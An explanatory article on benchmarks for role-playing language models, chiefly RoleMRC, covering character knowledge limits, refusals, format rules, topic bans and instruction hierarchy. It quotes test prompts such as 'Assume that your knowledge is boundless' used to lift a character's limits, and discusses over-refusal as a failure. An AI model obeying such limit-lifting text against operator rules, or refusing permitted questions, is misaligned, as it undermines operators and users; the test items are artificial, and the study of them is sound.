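# Testing whether role-playing language models decline questions beyond their knowledge and follow nested instructions

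## What the tests ask of a model playing a role

A large language model can speak as a character, such as Julius Caesar, a wizard from a novel, a shopkeeper in a video game, or an invented web developer. Someone describes the character in writing, and the model supplies that character's side of a conversation. The model was trained on far more text than any one person could read, so it can often answer questions that would baffle the character. It therefore has to hold back what the character wouldn't know, as well as get the voice right. It also has to follow any further rules set by the user or the company running the service, such as a word limit or a ban on certain subjects. Researchers have built tests of how well models hold back knowledge and follow these added rules.

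The role profile is the written description of the character, including its abilities, speech style and limits. Developers often place it in the system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the user's first message. System prompts can also contain other information and instructions. Those in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, a documentation page for its Claude apps, give the current date and encourage habits such as formatting code in Markdown. The knowledge boundary separates what the character could know from what it could not, regardless of what the model can answer. For example, Caesar could describe the campaign in Gaul but not the fall of Constantinople, even though the model playing him could give its exact date.

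### Evan Brightcode in five situations

*RoleMRC* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests both abilities together. MRC stands for machine reading comprehension, the task of answering a question from accompanying passages of text. One of its characters, Evan Brightcode, is a front-end developer, someone who builds the parts of a website that visitors see and click. He is asked what a full-stack developer is and which foods raise a person's count of platelets, the blood cells that help clotting. Each question comes with its own passages. Lu and colleagues count a question as inside the knowledge boundary if it closely matches the character's profile, and outside if it is very remote from it.

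The full-stack question is the easy case, and Evan should answer it by putting the facts from the passages in his own words. "I do the shop window; a full-stack developer does the window, the stockroom and the till" would be about right. An answer that gave the same facts in an encyclopedia's tone would be correct but would fail on style, which Lu and colleagues grade separately.

Evan should answer the question about platelets with an in-role refusal, such as "Blood counts are well outside my stack, sorry. Try a doctor," even if the underlying model could list a dozen foods. Lu and colleagues also wrote a second kind of reply, the attempt, in which the character admits the limit but tries to answer anyway. Evan might warn that he only knows web pages and then share what he understands from the passages. The data separates refusals from attempts. Only refusals count towards the score for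 respecting the knowledge boundary, while attempts count towards the score for style.

The full-stack question might also come with a format rule, such as a requirement to include an emoji or stay within a set number of words. A rule placed inside another instruction in this way is a nested instruction. Evan should give the same answer in the same voice, but in the required format. Lu and colleagues used rules about emojis, capital letters, punctuation marks and length. None of these is hard to follow on its own, but a model that has to follow one while playing a character can still lose either the rule or the character.

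The fourth situation begins after Evan has declined the platelet question. The user tells him that his knowledge is now limitless and presses him to answer. This is a multi-turn instruction, a rule given in one turn of a conversation that governs later replies. If the passages contain an answer, Evan should now try to give it, because only his role prevented him from answering and the user has just relaxed it. If they do not, he should still decline, because telling him that his knowledge is limitless adds no information to the passages.

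Lu and colleagues present the platelet example as a question outside Evan's field. By their method, such questions should have an answer in the passages, but this one is labelled "No Answer Present", so it is unclear whether the model should attempt an answer or refuse again. Refusing seems better, because the model would have to take a list of foods from its training or make it up, and the user would have no passage to check it against. Evan could fairly reply that he would happily use his new powers, but that he hasn't been told which foods work.

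In the last situation, Evan knows the answer and the passages contain it, but he must still decline. The question is the one about full-stack developers, but the system prompt now includes a rule that he may discuss only the weather. An acceptable reply would be "You've picked my favourite subject, and I'm only allowed to talk about the weather." The weather rule is a prioritised instruction, meaning that it comes from a higher-ranked source and must be followed when instructions conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual ranking, with system messages above user messages and user messages above the output of tools such as a web search. Under that ranking, the weather rule takes priority over the user's question. If the role profile is in the same system prompt, it ranks equally with the weather rule, since the usual scheme gives every instruction in one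 type of message equal standing. A model can still respect both by declining in Evan's voice, because the profile describes what he is able to discuss and the weather rule only limits what he is allowed to discuss.

Tests with more than a thousand items per model usually rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades each reply against written criteria. Lu and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo, which returned a 1 if the reply followed the rule for its situation and a 0 if it did not.

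They also trained models on similar material, using two common methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on example replies, so that it learns to produce similar ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and shifts the model towards the better one. For the platelet question, the better reply would be a refusal in Evan's voice and the worse one a plain refusal. Because both replies decline, a pair like this teaches the model more about how to decline than about when to do so.

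### Four reasons to decline

"I can't help with that" may be the right reply to both the platelet question and the full-stack question under the weather rule, but for unrelated reasons. The simplest way to tell the reasons apart is to ask what would have to change to make an answer acceptable.

| Reason to decline | Example | What would make an answer acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The character could not know | A front-end developer on platelet counts | A different character, such as a haematologist |
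| The passages lack the answer | Passages about blood that never mention food | Passages that contain the answer |
| The model itself does not know | A programming tool released after the model's training | A newer model, or access to a search engine |
| The operator forbids it | Web development under a weather-only rule | The operator lifting the rule |

The operator is the company or developer that deploys the model. A question is unanswerable if the passages supplied with it don't contain the answer. This holds whoever is asked, so a haematologist given the same passages should decline too. Safety refusals are a separate matter, since a model should refuse a harmful request whatever its role. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that most models justify these refusals on ethical grounds.

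Work on ordinary assistants covers part of this list. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of how language models abstain from answering, described the decision with three quantities, each running from 0 to 1. For a query x and a possible reply y, a(x) is the degree to which anyone could answer the query, c(x, y) is the model's confidence in its reply, and h is how well the query and the reply agree with human values. The degree of abstention, r(x, y), follows from them:

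- r = 1, and the model declines outright, if any of the three is 0.
- r = 0, and the model answers in full, if all of them are 1.
- In every other case a function M, which the designer of the system chooses, combines the three and settles how much the model holds back.

This formula gives the wrong result for Evan. With good passages the platelet question is answerable, a capable model is confident of its answer, and a list of foods harms nobody. All three quantities are 1, so the formula calls for a full answer, which Evan should not give. Wen and colleagues were writing about assistants that speak as themselves, so they didn't need a term for what a character could know. Role-play needs that term and another for an operator's ban on a harmless subject, because the weather rule has nothing to do with answerability, confidence or values as they define them.

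The character's ignorance and the model's are especially easy to confuse, because both lead to the same words. *Staying In Character* (2026) sets multiple-choice questions about novels, with refusal as a fifth option, and marks the true answer as a failure when the character has no access to the fact. The opposite error is to credit a model with restraint when it simply doesn't know the answer. A model that has never learned which foods affect platelets will decline Evan's question regardless of who Evan is. To deal with this, *CHARM* (2026), a test built around characters from several cultures, includes extra questions about the same facts, asked while the model plays the figure they concern. If the model answers correctly in that role, its refusal in the original one is much better evidence that it was keeping to what the character knows.

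The tests also differ in how they treat replies that admit ignorance and then attempt an answer. Wen and colleagues class these as partial abstention and give the example "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...", which they call self-contradictory. For Lu and colleagues, such a reply can be exactly what the role requires. The multiple-choice format in *Staying In Character* doesn't allow it, because a model must choose either an answer or the refusal. So a model that habitually admits its character's limits and then answers could appear to stay within its character's knowledge on one test and to go beyond it on another.

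A model can also fail by over-refusing, which means declining a question that the character or the model should have answered. A model that had Evan plead ignorance of web development would play him as badly as one that had him lecture on haematology. The set needs the full-stack question as well as the platelet one because a model that declined everything would otherwise score perfectly.

### How the tests developed

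In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "character hallucination" for a model showing knowledge its character could not have. They observed that a person from ancient Rome should be confused if asked how to write Python, whereas a language model tends to start coding. They trained separate models to be Beethoven, Cleopatra, Caesar and six other figures, and added a small number of "protective" scenes to the training material, in which a persistent questioner raises things the character could not know and the character responds with bewilderment. They reported that the trained models also professed ignorance when asked new questions. In *TimeChara*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024) tied the limit of a character's knowledge to a moment in a story, so that Harry Potter in his fifth year at school should not know whom he will marry. Meanwhile, security researchers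 had been developing rules about whose instructions come first. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared existing models to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed that models should follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. RoleMRC combined the two lines of research in February 2025. Lu and colleagues compared it with eight earlier role-playing datasets, and by their count none included conversations in which the character also had to follow added rules of format, refusal or priority.

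### Where both abilities matter

A character who knows too much spoils a game. If a player whispers a plan to an ally, a guard on the far side of a wall must not react to it. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, points out that games and agent simulations already record what each character can hear, see and understand, so the software often has data on the limits of a character's knowledge. The guard's lines may also have to fit a text box or a format the game can read, which is a nested instruction in the sense above. In stories, a character who knows too much can also give away the plot. Ahn and colleagues describe someone waiting for a new television adaptation of books already in print, who would rather talk to a character from the middle of the plot than to one who knows the ending.

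Role-playing errors can spoil research as well as enjoyment. Shao and colleagues list social science among the uses for simulated people. If a researcher simulates a village to study how a rumour spreads, and the villagers can draw on facts that nobody told them, the researcher learns little about rumours. The villagers must also follow the experiment's rules over many turns, including rules that change partway through.

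Customer service depends more on the operator's limits. A shop's assistant has a name, a manner and a narrow remit, and the shop does not want it to give medical advice, even if a customer asks for it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) says that deployed products set policies and task boundaries in system and developer messages, and that models should follow users' requests only where they do not conflict with these. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's "chain of command", which gives every instruction from OpenAI, a developer or a user a level of authority. Some of its rules are fixed, but many are defaults, such as tone, that developers and users may change. A model therefore has to work out whether a user's request breaks a limit or only changes a default.

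A model's reasons to decline can overlap in practice. In the system prompt for its own apps, Anthropic writes that Claude knows nothing about its products beyond the facts given there and has no access to the documentation. It then instructs Claude to answer questions about message limits or prices by saying that it doesn't know and pointing to the support site. The reply follows an operator's rule but is worded as ignorance, so a grader who saw only the reply could not tell whether the model lacked the fact or was following the instruction.

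## How RoleMRC turns a one-line persona into test questions

A refusal is easier to grade if the proper reason for it is settled before the model replies. In RoleMRC, Lu and colleagues labeled each question with the right kind of reply based on how they constructed it, so nobody had to decide case by case what a persona like Evan Brightcode knows. This let them produce tens of thousands of examples, but a flaw in the method can mislabel many of them.

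### From one sentence to a character

The characters started as 10,500 one-sentence descriptions of people, which Lu and colleagues drew at random from PersonaHub, an open-source collection. One of them is "A local business owner interested in economic trends". OpenAI's GPT-4o then expanded each sentence into a role profile with seven parts:

- name and brief description
- abilities and skills
- speech style
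- personality
- past experience and background
- ability and knowledge boundaries
- speech examples.

The prompt for this step included one finished profile as an example, for Thorin Ironfoot, a dwarf who suggests hobbies and activities. GPT-4o had to keep everything in the original sentence, avoid contradicting it, and add vivid traits, such as a catchphrase or a surprising experience. Thorin, for example, came second in the third Dwarf Kingdom Dance Competition. Lu and colleagues checked the results by hand and filtered them by format, removing 333 and leaving about 10,200 roles.

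That single example may have strongly shaped the profiles. The part on Thorin's limits begins with his creativity, then restricts his expertise to "non-technical and non-specialized fields", and ends with projects on which he "may not provide detailed advice". Evan's follows the same formula, beginning with his front-end skills, then excluding back-end systems (the parts of a website that run on a server), and ending with databases and server configuration, on which he "may not provide in-depth advice". Two profiles can't establish how common this formula is among 10,200. The formula still leaves room for basic advice. Evan could give some about databases, so a model that had him refuse outright would be stricter than his profile.

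In any case, Lu and colleagues didn't write their test questions from this part of the profile. They found existing questions with a search.

### The nearest question and the furthest

The questions come from MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset built from search engine queries. Each item has a question, a set of web passages, and either an answer or a note that the passages contain none. Lu and colleagues took 808,700 items from its training set and compared them with every role profile.

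For this they used an embedding model, SFR-Embedding, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts on related subjects get similar lists. If p is the list for a profile and m is the list for a reading-comprehension item, the match score is their inner product:

s(p, m) = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ

A higher score means a closer match. For each role, Lu and colleagues treated the question with the highest score as inside the knowledge boundary and the one with the lowest as outside it. Evan's nearest question, about full-stack developers, scored 0.64, and his furthest, about foods and platelets, scored 0.25. For Jessica Thompson, a resilient local business owner, the nearest question is about resilience and the furthest is about converting Fahrenheit to Celsius.

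This takes little effort and works for any character, including ones nobody has written about before. But it tests only the two ends of the scale. The roughly 800,000 other items, which fall between 0.25 and 0.64 for Evan, are left unlabeled, and they include the difficult questions. For example, a user might ask him how to set up a database for a small website, which is close to the limit in his profile. Because that question is also about computing, it would score far too high to be his furthest match. So the question he is supposed to decline is very unlikely to come from the one limit his profile states.

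A simple program could sort Evan's two questions correctly, without understanding who Evan is, by computing the same score and declining anything below 0.45. A good result on such pairs is therefore evidence that a model can detect when a subject is far from its role, but much weaker evidence that it can identify the limits of the character's competence.

A second problem, which harder questions alone wouldn't fix, is that the score measures how closely two texts are related, and people know plenty of things unrelated to their work. Jessica Thompson may well be able to convert a temperature, or at least remember roughly how, but the label still requires her to plead ignorance. The opposite error is also possible. If a persona described a student who was failing calculus, the nearest question would probably be about calculus, and the label would require the student to get it right.

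The part of the profile on limits could even make this worse. If the search used the whole profile, mentioning databases probably brought Evan's profile closer to questions about databases, even though it lists them as something he can't do. Lu and colleagues mention a review before they assigned the labels, but their account of this step gives no criteria, so it is hard to tell whether the review would have caught such cases.

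Other researchers have set the limit in ways that don't depend on subject matter. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026) defines a ceiling on competence outside the role text and tests whether the model's performance stays within it. Under that approach, the failing student would have to score like one, however often the profile mentioned calculus. *Staying In Character* uses the same eight novels for both 2,442 questions that the character could answer at a given point in the story and 1,944 that the character could not. The questions were checked against the scenes they came from. A question that Harry should decline can then be about the same people and places as one he should answer, so the subject no longer reveals which is which.

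Both approaches would have been hard to apply to 10,200 invented people. There is no novel to check for what Evan has seen, and someone would have had to decide independently how good each character is at each subject. As a smaller fix, Lu and colleagues could probably have taken some items from the middle of the range, had people decide whether the character would know the answer, and kept the items those people agreed on. Even a few hundred would have given the test some difficult cases.

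### Four kinds of reply

Once each role had its two questions, Lu and colleagues needed replies to them. They used four kinds.

| Kind of reply | Question used | Is the answer in the passages? | What the character should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Nearest | Yes | Give the answer in the character's voice |
| No answer | Nearest | No | Decline because the passages lack the answer |
| Refusal | Furthest | Yes | Decline because the character wouldn't know |
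| Attempt | Furthest | Yes | Admit the limit, then try to answer |

Each kind has a version with narration and one without, making eight types with 1,000 examples each. Narration is a short stage direction in brackets, such as Evan looking intently at his screen while a speed test runs. For replies without narration, Lu and colleagues also deleted the stage directions from the profile's speech examples so that the model would have none to copy.

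For the "answer" type, GPT-4o rewrote the MS MARCO answer in the character's voice. For each of the other three types, it started from one of ten seed scripts, plain sentences that Lu and colleagues had prepared by hand. The "no answer" scripts give the passages as the reason for not answering, and the "refusal" scripts give the limits of the character's knowledge and skills. The "attempt" scripts give the same reason as the "refusal" scripts but add an offer to try. GPT-4o had to repeat everything in the plain version, including any excuses, and add only narration.

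The best part of the design is that the seed script had already fixed whether to decline and why, so GPT-4o could change only the manner of the reply. The plain sentence could also serve as the worse reply in preference training.

The seed scripts carry some conventions of reading tests into the role-play. The "no answer" questions are the closest to the character's own field. If Evan is asked about React, which he uses every day, and the passages don't contain the answer, the label requires him to decline, although a real front-end developer would answer from experience. That makes sense for an assistant whose operator wants every statement to come from supplied documents, but it is rather odd for a character who is supposed to be an expert. A model could lose marks here by playing Evan well.

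In both "refusal" and "attempt" items, the question is remote from the role and the passages contain the answer, so without a further instruction, a model could only guess which of two reasonable replies is expected. The grading instructions make an exception for cases where the model must answer regardless of what the character knows, so the "attempt" items may include an instruction to do so. Lu and colleagues don't mention one when they describe how they made these items.

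Attempts and refusals both average about 48 words, although an attempt should be longer because it should contain an admission and then an answer. The seed scripts for attempts stop at the offer to try, and GPT-4o was told not to add anything. Lu and colleagues may have attached short answers from MS MARCO before the rewriting. If they didn't, some of the example attempts may contain an offer to answer but no answer, so it would be worth reading a sample before training on them.

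Evan's platelet question, labelled "No Answer Present", doesn't fit the table. The most likely explanation is that the published profile shows the raw search results, and that Lu and colleagues left Evan out when they later picked roles for refusals and attempts. If so, their main example of a question outside the boundary shouldn't be in the finished dataset. If the dataset does include such questions, the character would have two reasons to decline, and the label would record only one.

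GPT-4o wrote both the profiles, including the speech examples, and the replies that were supposed to match them, which also affects how useful the style labels are. A model imitating its own idea of an enthusiastic web developer has an easier task than one working from a novelist's character, whose voice may be inconsistent or hard to pin down. GPT-4o's replies resembled the reference replies slightly more than those of the older gpt-3.5-turbo did, and Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's role in producing the data may be part of the reason.

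### A claim of limitless knowledge

The first of the three added rules is the multi-turn instruction. Lu and colleagues took the "no answer" and "refusal" items, in which the character has just declined, and added a second user message, which has ten possible wordings. One is "Assume that your knowledge is boundless, answer the last question again." In others, the user orders the character to disregard the limits of the role.

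As with Evan, the right response depends on why the character declined the first time. Jessica Thompson should now attempt the temperature question, since its passages contain the conversion. If she had declined a question about resilience because the passages lacked the answer, she should decline again when given the same message.

This test is clever because a model can't pass it by always responding the same way. If the two cases are equally common, a model that always gives in to the user will be right half the time, as will one that never does. The six general-purpose models that Lu and colleagues tested without further training scored between 49% and 61% on this part, about what a model would score by guessing or by always responding the same way.

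A model trained on RoleMRC might still learn to look for certain phrases in the character's first reply without going back to the passages. These conversations have two turns, so the model can presumably read that reply, which came from a seed script. If the reply mentions the passages, the model should decline again, and if it mentions knowledge and skills, the model should try to answer. Lu and colleagues could test for this shortcut by replacing the first reply with a neutral one, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that," and checking whether the score drops.

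### Format rules

For nested instructions, Lu and colleagues wrote 20 rules about the form of a reply and applied them to the "answer" and "no answer" items. Some rules are easy to check, such as ending with an exclamation mark, using no punctuation, or putting a fixed tag before and after the reply. Others require a metaphor, a joke, a riddle, a famous motto, or a reply in another language. GPT-4o then edited the existing replies to follow the rules.

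GPT-4o's instructions for this edit sometimes conflict. It had to keep everything in the original reply and add nothing new, but one rule limits the reply to fewer than five words, and the original answers average about 39, too many to condense that far without losing content. Half the time, GPT-4o also had to include a stage direction. A rule that asks for a joke or a quotation can't be followed without adding something. GPT-4o must have broken one instruction or the other in these cases, so the reference replies are a poor guide to what a good reply looks like. The rules are still usable if a grader checks only whether the model followed them.

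Several of the rules describe preferences instead of giving orders, such as that the model loves to use emojis or prefers a list format. A person who loves emojis may still send a message without one. Every rule also begins by telling the model that it is a helpful AI assistant, which is awkward in a prompt meant to make it play Evan. Dropping Evan's voice at this point is still a mistake, but the wording somewhat encourages it.

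Lu and colleagues never combined a format rule with a question beyond the character's knowledge. So RoleMRC doesn't test whether Evan could decline the platelet question in the form of a poem, although this is the most direct way to combine the two abilities the dataset is about. The only rule they added to such questions is the claim of limitless knowledge, which cancels the refusal.

### Topic bans

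The prioritised instructions are 15 system rules, each of which confines the model to a single subject, such as the weather, gardening, travel, personal finance or computer programming. Lu and colleagues applied them to "answer" items, and the right reply is always a refusal. GPT-4o wrote these refusals from five further seed scripts, all of which cite the system's rules. This keeps the reason clear but can sound strange in character, as when a dwarf apologises for his "systematic limitations" and so reveals that he is software.

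A more serious problem is that a correct answer could be scored as a mistake. A topic ban calls for a refusal only if the question is off the permitted topic, and the questions here are the ones that best match each role. If Evan were allowed to answer only questions about computer programming, he should still answer the one about full-stack developers, but this would be scored as a mistake because the label calls for a refusal. The same could happen to a keen gardener under the gardening rule or an investor under the finance rule.

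How often this happens depends on how Lu and colleagues paired bans with questions. If they drew the bans evenly at random and each question belonged to exactly one of the 15 subjects, one label in 15 would be wrong. Many questions belong to none of the subjects, which would lower the rate, but overlap between subjects would raise it. For example, programming includes git, a tool for tracking code changes, which has its own rule, and fitness overlaps with athletic training.

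A person or a model could easily check whether each question falls under the permitted subject before attaching a ban, and pick another ban if it does. Lu and colleagues mention no such step in their account of how they built these items. They have published their code and data, so anyone relying on this part of the test can look for a check in the code or go through the pairs by hand. Some of the pairs that don't conflict would also be worth keeping, with the label changed to "answer", because a model can currently get full marks by refusing whenever there is a topic rule, whatever the question is.

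### The size of the dataset and the test

RoleMRC contains 37,900 instructions. About 24,000 have a single example reply, for supervised fine-tuning, and about 14,000 have a better and a worse reply, for preference training. The first group includes 10,000 conversations that average a little over nine turns. Half are free chats and half are discussions of a passage. The rest of the group consists of 8,000 single-turn questions of the eight types and 6,000 items with added rules.

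The 14,000 pairs split into 8,000 and 6,000, the same sizes as those last two sets. Lu and colleagues describe making only 1,000 examples of each single-turn type, so the pairs probably reuse the same questions with a worse reply added. If so, there are closer to 24,000 different conversations than the headline 37,900.

The test set has 1,400 items, which Lu and colleagues describe as similar to the single-turn questions and the items with added rules. The long conversations don't count towards any of the scores. The last column of the table below gives the number of items that best fits the percentages they published for each part.

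| Part of the test | Items that count towards it | Likely number |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge boundary | Answer, refusal | 600 |
| Role style | Answer, no answer, refusal, attempt | 400 |
| Multi-turn instructions | No answer and refusal, with a claim of limitless knowledge | 400 |
| Nested instructions | Answer and no answer, with a format rule | 158 |
| Prioritised instructions | Answer, with a topic ban | 42 |

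These add up to 1,600, presumably because some items count towards both knowledge and style. The "no answer" items don't affect the knowledge score, which fits the distinction between what a character doesn't know and what the passages don't contain.

The topic-ban scores in the last row are the most worrying. Topic bans are the largest group of added rules in the training data, with 2,400 examples, but the smallest in the test, with 42. Each test reply therefore counts for 2.4 percentage points. Three wrong labels, about what the one-in-15 estimate would give, could move a model's score by seven points.

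Reported scores for GPT-4o on this part vary widely. Lu and colleagues reported 28.57%, which would be 12 replies out of 42. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported 0.66 in *MOA*, which presents a method for training role-playing models towards several goals at once. If they used the same 42 items, the scores differ by about 16 replies. That is too many to put down to chance, so the version of GPT-4o, the prompts or the judge probably differed. Liao and colleagues also trained models on RoleMRC, so any wrong labels in the topic bans may have gone into their models as well as into the test.

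## Other kinds of limit on what a character can know

There is no way to look up how much a front-end developer knows about databases, so RoleMRC's labels depend on a match score. Other researchers chose limits they could look up, such as the chapter a story has reached, the year a person died or the facts in a biography. Nearly all the models in these tests date from 2023 to early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but they still show which kinds of limit were hardest for those models.

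### A point in a story

Ahn and colleagues built TimeChara from the Harry Potter, *Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *Hunger Games* novels. It has 14 characters, 219 pairings of a character with a moment in the plot, and 10,895 questions. For each scene, GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence summary and listed the people present. The labels follow almost automatically from the order of the scenes and these lists. A character should know nothing about a scene that comes later in the books than their assigned moment. For an earlier scene, the list shows whether they were there.

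In one scene, Harry and Ron fly an enchanted car to Hogwarts at the start of their second year, and the user asks how the character felt at the time. Harry in his first year should not know what the user means. Ron at Halloween in his second year should remember being in the car. Hermione at the same Halloween may talk about the journey but shouldn't claim to have been on it.

Ahn and colleagues checked the scene summaries themselves and kept 1,643 of 1,957, dropping those that were vague or could fit several events. They then paid online workers to review 100 items. The workers judged 92% of the lists of participants accurate and 95% of the reference replies consistent with what the character knew. In an earlier trial with 200 items, workers judged only 75% of the reference replies consistent. The researchers concluded that some workers hadn't understood the idea, and dropped nine of them.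 That explanation may be right, but the lower figure also suggests that the labels are less obvious to readers than they seem.

They scored models on a sample of 600 questions. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o gave acceptable replies to 90% of questions about events the character had attended, 74% about events the character had missed, and only 46% about the character's future, although it had been instructed not to mention anything later than the character's point in the story. Giving a model more of the book could lower its score. When GPT-4 Turbo received passages retrieved from the whole series, its score on questions about the future fell from 46.5% to 33.5%.

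A better remedy was to have the model identify the event's book and chapter, then remind it to stay silent if the event was in the character's future. This raised GPT-4o's score on future events to 94.5%, so the model could usually place an event in the plot but often didn't unless prompted. Its score on events the character had attended fell to 83%, because it sometimes misplaced an event or the people in it during the extra steps.

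Later tests, including *Staying In Character*, record whether the character can know each fact. Zhang puts hidden facts in the prompt and marks them as inaccessible.

### After the character's death

*Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler limit, the character's date of death. It asked models playing 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993 to name presidents of the United States. Some questions identified the president by number, such as the 41st, and others by a year up to three decades before or after the character's death. The dates determined whether the character could know the answer, so people checked only the grading. GPT-4o-mini graded the replies and agreed with people on more than 95% of a sample.

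When asked about facts from after their character's death, Llama 3.1 8B declined 18.7% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%, while Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 nano almost never declined. Bai and colleagues counted declining and answering separately because Llama also gave an answer in 60% of the cases where it declined. Playing Marie Curie, whose husband died in 1906, Llama said that it didn't know the 46th president, then added, "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden."

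The prompt probably explains part of these low rates. It included instructions to play the role and output only the answer, but none to limit what the character knew. When Bai and colleagues gave the death year and told the model to compare the dates before replying, Llama's rate of declining rose by 75.5 percentage points, to about 94%. But its accuracy on the remaining questions fell by 6.5 points.

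Llama was already less accurate when playing a role. It named every president correctly without a role, but only 92% with one. Its accuracy in judging whether a given artwork came out in a given year fell from 85% to 38.6%. A role can therefore make a model's answers less accurate, as well as fail to make it withhold what the character wouldn't know.

Llama's behaviour changed gradually with the year, whereas it should have changed sharply at some year if the model had been applying a limit with the wrong date. Bai and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read from the model's internal state whether the character was dead or alive, and these did worse the closer the year was to the death. Llama seems to have represented only roughly when its characters died, which would explain why stating the year helped so much.

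### False statements about the character

A question can also contain a mistake that the character ought to notice. In *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024) built RoleKE-Bench to test this, with 990 questions about nine characters, including Beethoven, Socrates and Lord Voldemort. Each pair of questions is based on one true statement from Wikipedia.

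GPT-4o altered each statement in two ways. A known knowledge error changes a detail that the character could correct. For example, a question says that Beethoven's friend Karl Amenda taught him the violin and viola, and Beethoven should answer that it was his relative Franz Rovantini. An unknown knowledge error brings in something from outside the character's world. For example, Martin Luther King Jr. should be puzzled when asked whether he is the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language. Three graduate students reviewed the items, and the test includes only those that all three accepted.

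None of the 21 models did well. GPT-4o caught 44% of the known errors and 52% of the unknown ones, and Llama 3 70B had the best score on unknown errors, at 65%. The published average for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on known errors is 60%, but its scores on the four types of question behind that figure average about 47%.

The remedies that Zhang and colleagues tried suggest that the two kinds of error are different problems. Showing Llama 3 8B four worked examples raised its score on unknown errors from 58% to 79%, but left its score on known errors almost unchanged, at 28%. Retrieving passages from the character's Wikipedia page raised the score on known errors from 27% to 49%, but helped much less with unknown errors. Worked examples can show a model how a puzzled character talks, but they don't supply facts about the character's life, such as who taught Beethoven the viola.

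Their own method has the model recall related facts, look them up and then argue against the question. With this method, Llama 3 8B reached 65% on known errors and 91% on unknown ones. However, all 990 questions contain an error, so a model that treated every question as wrong would also do well on much of this test.

### Four questions for Gandalf

In *Tell Me What You Don't Know*, Liu, An and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by mixing answerable questions with four kinds of conflicting ones. Their dataset, RoleRef, extends TimeChara and contains 44,763 questions. GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference replies from profiles and summaries of the novels. The table gives their examples for a model playing Gandalf and the scores of two of the 11 models they tested.

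| Kind of question | Example | Number | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | A question that fits what Gandalf knows | 11,838 | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| Role setting | Why did Aunt Petunia dye Dudley's old clothes for Harry Potter? | 16,455 | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Role profile | How can I become as omnipotent as you? (His profile says he isn't.) | 2,177 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Factual knowledge | How did you use invisibility spells to evade the Black Riders? (He didn't.) | 12,189 | 1.49 | 1.03 |
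| Absent knowledge | Were you there when Goldberry said farewell to Frodo? (He wasn't.) | 2,104 | 1.38 | 0.75 |

The role-setting and role-profile questions conflict with text in the prompt. The factual and absent knowledge questions conflict only with the story, which the model has to remember from its training. This distinction had a large effect on scores. Ten of the 11 models scored above 1.8 on role-setting questions, but none reached 1.5 on factual or absent knowledge. When playing Gandalf, models readily declined to discuss Harry Potter but often went along with false claims about Gandalf's own adventures.

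Each score is the average of nine ratings from 0 to 2 by GPT-4o. Only two of the nine measure whether the model refuses or notices a mistake, so the scores aren't refusal rates. The others cover things like style, personality and the quality of the conversation. A fluent reply in Gandalf's voice can therefore get a fair score even if it fails to refuse or notice the mistake, so the real gap in refusals is probably wider than it appears from the table.

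Liu and colleagues checked 100 random items by hand and found that the reference reply suited the character's knowledge in 93 of them. Absent-knowledge questions make up less than 5% of the dataset, so the sample probably included only about five. Their labels therefore had the least checking, even though models found these questions hardest.

Role-setting questions are ordinary questions taken from characters in other series. As with Evan's question about platelets, the subject alone shows that they are outside the character's knowledge, which is a weakness of the test. *CHARM* also includes questions about people from outside the character's world, and it uses newer models and reviewers from each culture.

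### Why models missed some conflicts

Liu and colleagues tried to explain the gap by looking at the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a question. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from these numbers whether the model should answer or decline. The probes did better on conflicts with the prompt than on conflicts with the story.

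They then used t-SNE, a method that plots long lists of numbers as points on a flat map, with similar ones close together. Questions that conflicted with the prompt were separate from the answerable ones, in what Liu and colleagues call a rejection region. Most questions that conflicted with the story overlapped with the answerable ones, in what they call a direct response region. They suggest this overlap is why a model playing Gandalf tends to go along with a question about whether he recommended the Prancing Pony inn as a safe place for Frodo and his friends to stay.

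In the novel, Tom Bombadil sends the hobbits to the Prancing Pony, so the question about the inn contains a mistake. In the 2001 film, however, Gandalf arranges to meet Frodo there. A model that answers yes may be correct about the film, and the label is right only if the model is playing the Gandalf of the book.

Part of the pattern on the maps may also simply reflect differences in subject. A question about Aunt Petunia would probably sit apart from questions about Middle-earth even if the model hadn't noticed any conflict. The role-profile questions are better evidence because they concern Gandalf himself. But an overlap on the map can't show whether a model never learned the fact or knew it and failed to use it.

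### Editing the hidden states

Liu and colleagues then tested whether changing the hidden states would change the replies. They adapted a method from earlier work that needs no further training. For each character, they collected N conflicting questions and N answerable ones and paired them up. If cᵢ and nᵢ are the hidden states for the two questions in a pair at one layer, the average difference gives a "rejection direction" for that layer:

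d = (1/N) × [(c₁ − n₁) + (c₂ − n₂) + … + (c_N − n_N)]

Some of the numbers in d vary a lot from pair to pair, which suggests that they have little to do with refusing. The method sets these to zero, leaving a cleaner direction, d′. When a new question arrives with hidden state h, the method measures how closely h points along d′, using the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is above a threshold θ, it makes this change:

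h → h + λd′

The number λ sets the size of the push. Below the threshold, the hidden state stays as it is.

Liu and colleagues define the direct response region as everything below this threshold, so their method gives no push on questions that look answerable at every layer, even though models need the most help with those questions.

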